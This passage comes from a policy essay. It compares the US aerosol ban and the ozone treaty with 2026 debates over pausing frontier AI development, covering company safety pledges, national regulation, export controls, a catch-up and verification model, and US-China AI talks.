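This response was fast compared with the European Community's, which took two years to answer the US aerosol ban with a milder measure. The step was also easy to copy, since evaluators do not by themselves slow anyone down. Altman also had his own reasons to welcome evaluators only weeks after the Hugging Face reports.

Companies can also withdraw a promise more easily than a government can repeal a rule. The aerosol ban outlasted an administration that disliked regulation and would probably never have written it. In February 2026, under commercial pressure, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. It would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Rivals will take this into account when deciding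 how much to trust the next such pledge.

Anthropic's new policy makes its promise conditional, as Coleman recommended, but the condition is the wrong one because it depends on Anthropic's lead rather than on what others agree to do. A competitor can release Anthropic from the promise by catching up, so the policy gives competitors no reason to slow down.

Foreign governments will also weigh what American officials say. In the same month that OpenAI shelved its model, Trump said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue*. American negotiators on AI would have to explain away the president's statement, as negotiators in 1987 had to do when the interior secretary recommended hats and dark glasses.

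### Why companies ask for wider rules

On 9 September 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. States had already begun to act. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires developers of the most advanced models to register from November 2026, according to WXXI News and Mondaq.

The position of AI companies in 2026 may resemble DuPont's when it shifted in 1986. In both cases the administration disliked regulation, but companies faced rules from elsewhere, a federal court in 1986 and state legislatures in 2026. A company that must obey several state laws may prefer one national law, just as American CFC producers came to prefer a treaty to rules that bound them alone. Businesses also worry about rules that differ between countries. *Look to the Skies* cites an International Chamber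 of Commerce report that differing national AI standards already raise the cost of doing business.

But the timing is less clear than it was in 1986. OpenAI was answering for the Hugging Face attack, and a senator opened an investigation into it the same week. A company in that position might ask for regulation to share the blame or to look responsible. Registering with New York is a much lighter burden than the 85 percent cut in CFC production that EPA officials were discussing when DuPont changed its mind. Telling these motives apart would require internal company records, which eventually explained some of DuPont's reasoning.

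Critics already suspect the profit motive. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, argues that the regulation Amodei wants would entrench Anthropic and weaken its competitors. The ozone history suggests that the rules could do this and still be good. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that CFC producers expected a treaty to create new and more profitable chemical markets. The treaty still protected the ozone layer. The more useful warning from 1986 is that rules backed by industry may be weak. The Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy asked only for slower growth, and after Montreal EPA settled for the treaty's 50 percent cut. A national AI law that overrode state laws could likewise limit how strict regulation gets, especially if the companies wrote the first draft.

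A national law would also not bind foreign rivals. In the CFC case, the competitive motive helped because American companies could restrain European producers only through an international agreement. American AI companies that fear Chinese competition could instead ask for tighter export controls. The United States already restricts China's access to advanced chips, though it licenses some sales, such as Nvidia's H200 processors (VOA). Tighter controls would slow Chinese rivals without slowing the American companies. As long as export controls look effective, domestic regulation gives American companies less reason to want a treaty.

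Unilateral restraint may not be effective for long. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* argues that US export controls on chips moved capability elsewhere instead of stopping it. Within a year of the tighter controls, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was making advanced chips for Huawei phones. If American companies came to share that view, they would find a treaty more attractive.

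### The argument over acting first

Amodei set out his case and made the commitment on evaluators in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The commitment was the first of his three steps and the only one Anthropic took alone. The others were coordination among companies on the pace of progress and cooperation between countries. Nearly 1,400 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in *Look to the Skies*).

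Neither document asks the United States to do what it did in 1978. Amodei would go first on openness but wait for others before slowing down, and the employees want governments to prepare for a joint slowdown. The campaign group PauseAI wants the United States, or even California alone, to pause, but it says nobody can expect a country or company to give up its competitive advantage for long while others continue. Ansari's call for Congress to pause development is closer to the aerosol ban, although the ban took away the CFC industry's most replaceable product and a pause would take away the AI industry's most valuable one.

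On the other side, Anthropic's change of policy in February amounts to an admission that a company without a comfortable lead cannot risk stopping. Trump makes a similar argument for the country. He promised in September never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press report *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*, and he wants to preserve American leadership. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that companies and policymakers fear that slowing down alone would give China the lead.

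Amodei and his critics disagree less about the danger of acting alone than their public quarrel suggests, since both think a long unilateral pause would fail. They differ over whether others would follow a first step short of a pause, and over whether the government should seek a joint slowdown at all. The aerosol ban offers some evidence on the first question, because a few countries took similar steps and the Europeans took a smaller one, but it offers little on the second.

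### How quickly a rival could catch up

Under EPA's 1980 forecast, other countries would have needed years to replace the emissions removed by a deep American cut. AI companies, by contrast, think in terms of months. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models how long a paused leader would stay in front. The follower advances through its own research, which closes a fixed amount of the gap each month, and by copying the leader, which closes a fixed share of whatever gap remains. Copying slows as the follower gets closer, because there is less left to copy, so catching up takes longer than the original lead. If *u* is the ratio of copying to own research when the leader stops, then

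catch-up time = lead × (1 + *u*) ln(1 + *u*) / *u*.

If the lead is six months and *u* is 3.9, which means that copying supplies 80 percent of the follower's progress, the follower needs about 12 months. It would need only six if it learned nothing from the leader. With Finke's figure of seven months, the formula gives the United States between seven and 14 months.

The model allows for a good deal of restraint short of a full stop. A leader normally puts half of its computing power into making its systems more capable, but in Gan's baseline it could cut that to about 0.9 percent and never fall behind, because the follower's own research is so slow. This result depends on the follower being weak, since one with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Two large American companies are closer to being equals in this way than the United States and China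 are, so a company that pauses alone probably has less time than a country.

When one country holds back, being overtaken by others matters more in AI than it did with CFCs. Each ton of CFCs that Americans did not release slightly reduced the damage to the ozone layer, whatever the Europeans did. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone. If so, one country's restraint only postpones the danger, unless someone uses the time to make the systems safer.

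Gan's model shows how much that use of time could matter. When both countries race, the chance of catastrophe is 80 percent. If the leader alone pauses for a year and continues its safety research, the chance falls to 29 percent, close to the 27 percent with a joint pause. These numbers come from a scenario and are not estimates of the real danger. They also depend on the assumption that the first country to finish ends the danger from both. Dropping that assumption raises the chance of catastrophe with a two-year joint pause from 7 percent to 79 percent. The value of acting first therefore depends heavily on whether the leader, after finishing, can protect everyone from the follower.

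### Checking that others have stopped

CFC producers made a few chemicals in large factories and reported their output, whereas an AI agreement would need inspectors to check how companies were using their chips. *The Closing Window* describes a plan in which governments would move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres and track new chips from the factory. A single country could introduce some of this at home, but if it had already paused its own AI development, its rivals would have no reason to accept inspections in return for that pause.

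The inspections would not have to be perfect. In Gan's example, a joint pause is worth 2.5 to each country, a race is worth 1.0, and a secret advance that succeeds is worth 3.2. If the other country discovers the advance in time, the two return to racing. Cheating stops paying once the chance *p* of discovery satisfies

2.5 = 1.0*p* + 3.2(1 − *p*),

which gives a *p* of about 32 percent. At that level two-thirds of attempts to cheat would still succeed, but a government that calculated its interests this way would not try.

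An AI pause would become harder to keep over time because companies would keep acquiring chips, so a country that broke the agreement later could advance faster. In the example, the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to under six after two years. Inspectors must therefore work faster and spend more, and after about 19 months the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to the countries. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the agreement to nearly 32 months. CFC controls, by contrast, became easier to keep over time because companies closed factories and customers bought new equipment.

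### What companies can do that states cannot

For an AI company, SC Johnson is a better ozone comparison than the US government. It gave up CFC propellants before any federal rule required it to, and other large companies followed. This comparison is also more encouraging, though no writer on AI seems to have made it. But SC Johnson could switch to a cheaper gas and advertise the change to worried shoppers, whereas an AI company that stopped training stronger models would be asking customers to accept an older product.

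A company also lacks the powers that made American pressure effective in 1987. It cannot restrict imports, sign a treaty or bind its competitors at home. But it can act without waiting for Congress, and antitrust law makes acting alone easier than acting together. According to Lawfare, a company that decides for itself to pause raises little antitrust concern, because the main American law against collusion applies only to agreements. An agreement among companies to pause whenever a rival's model failed a safety test could be riskier. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) reports that people inside the leading companies worry about this risk.

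A company that offers to do more if others do the same might therefore get into legal trouble, even though this kind of offer suits a country best. A government could remove the obstacle by permitting safety agreements between companies, which would be far less burdensome than a pause.

The two cases differ most in how much money is at stake. CFCs brought in about 3 percent of DuPont's sales, according to *What does it take to ban a thing?*, and sprays were only part of that. Yet DuPont resisted further controls until 1986. Axios estimated in July 2026 that about 40 percent of the American stock market depended on expectations about AI.

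### The talks between the United States and China

In September 2026 the US and Chinese governments agreed to a dialogue on superintelligence that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). On 10 November, a week before Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said its purpose was to exchange methods for testing advanced models and set up a direct channel for the two sides to warn each other of serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After the meeting, Bessent said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but according to VOA, no written statement included this.

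This resembles the Vienna Convention, which set no limits on CFCs, but at Vienna governments at least agreed to resume talks on a binding protocol. Nothing Bessent described would limit how fast either country develops AI. At the UN in September 2026, Finland and Norway, which had helped draft the Vienna Convention, led a declaration calling for AI to stay under human control. More than 30 countries backed it. Neither Finland nor Norway builds the most advanced AI systems, so they have less to offer in a bargain than they had with CFCs.

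The United States could still use the dialogue to make the kind of conditional offer it never made on CFCs in 1980. Offering to slow down if China did the same would be much less risky for the United States than a pause announced in advance. But the offer would have to come from a president who has said he will not slow down.
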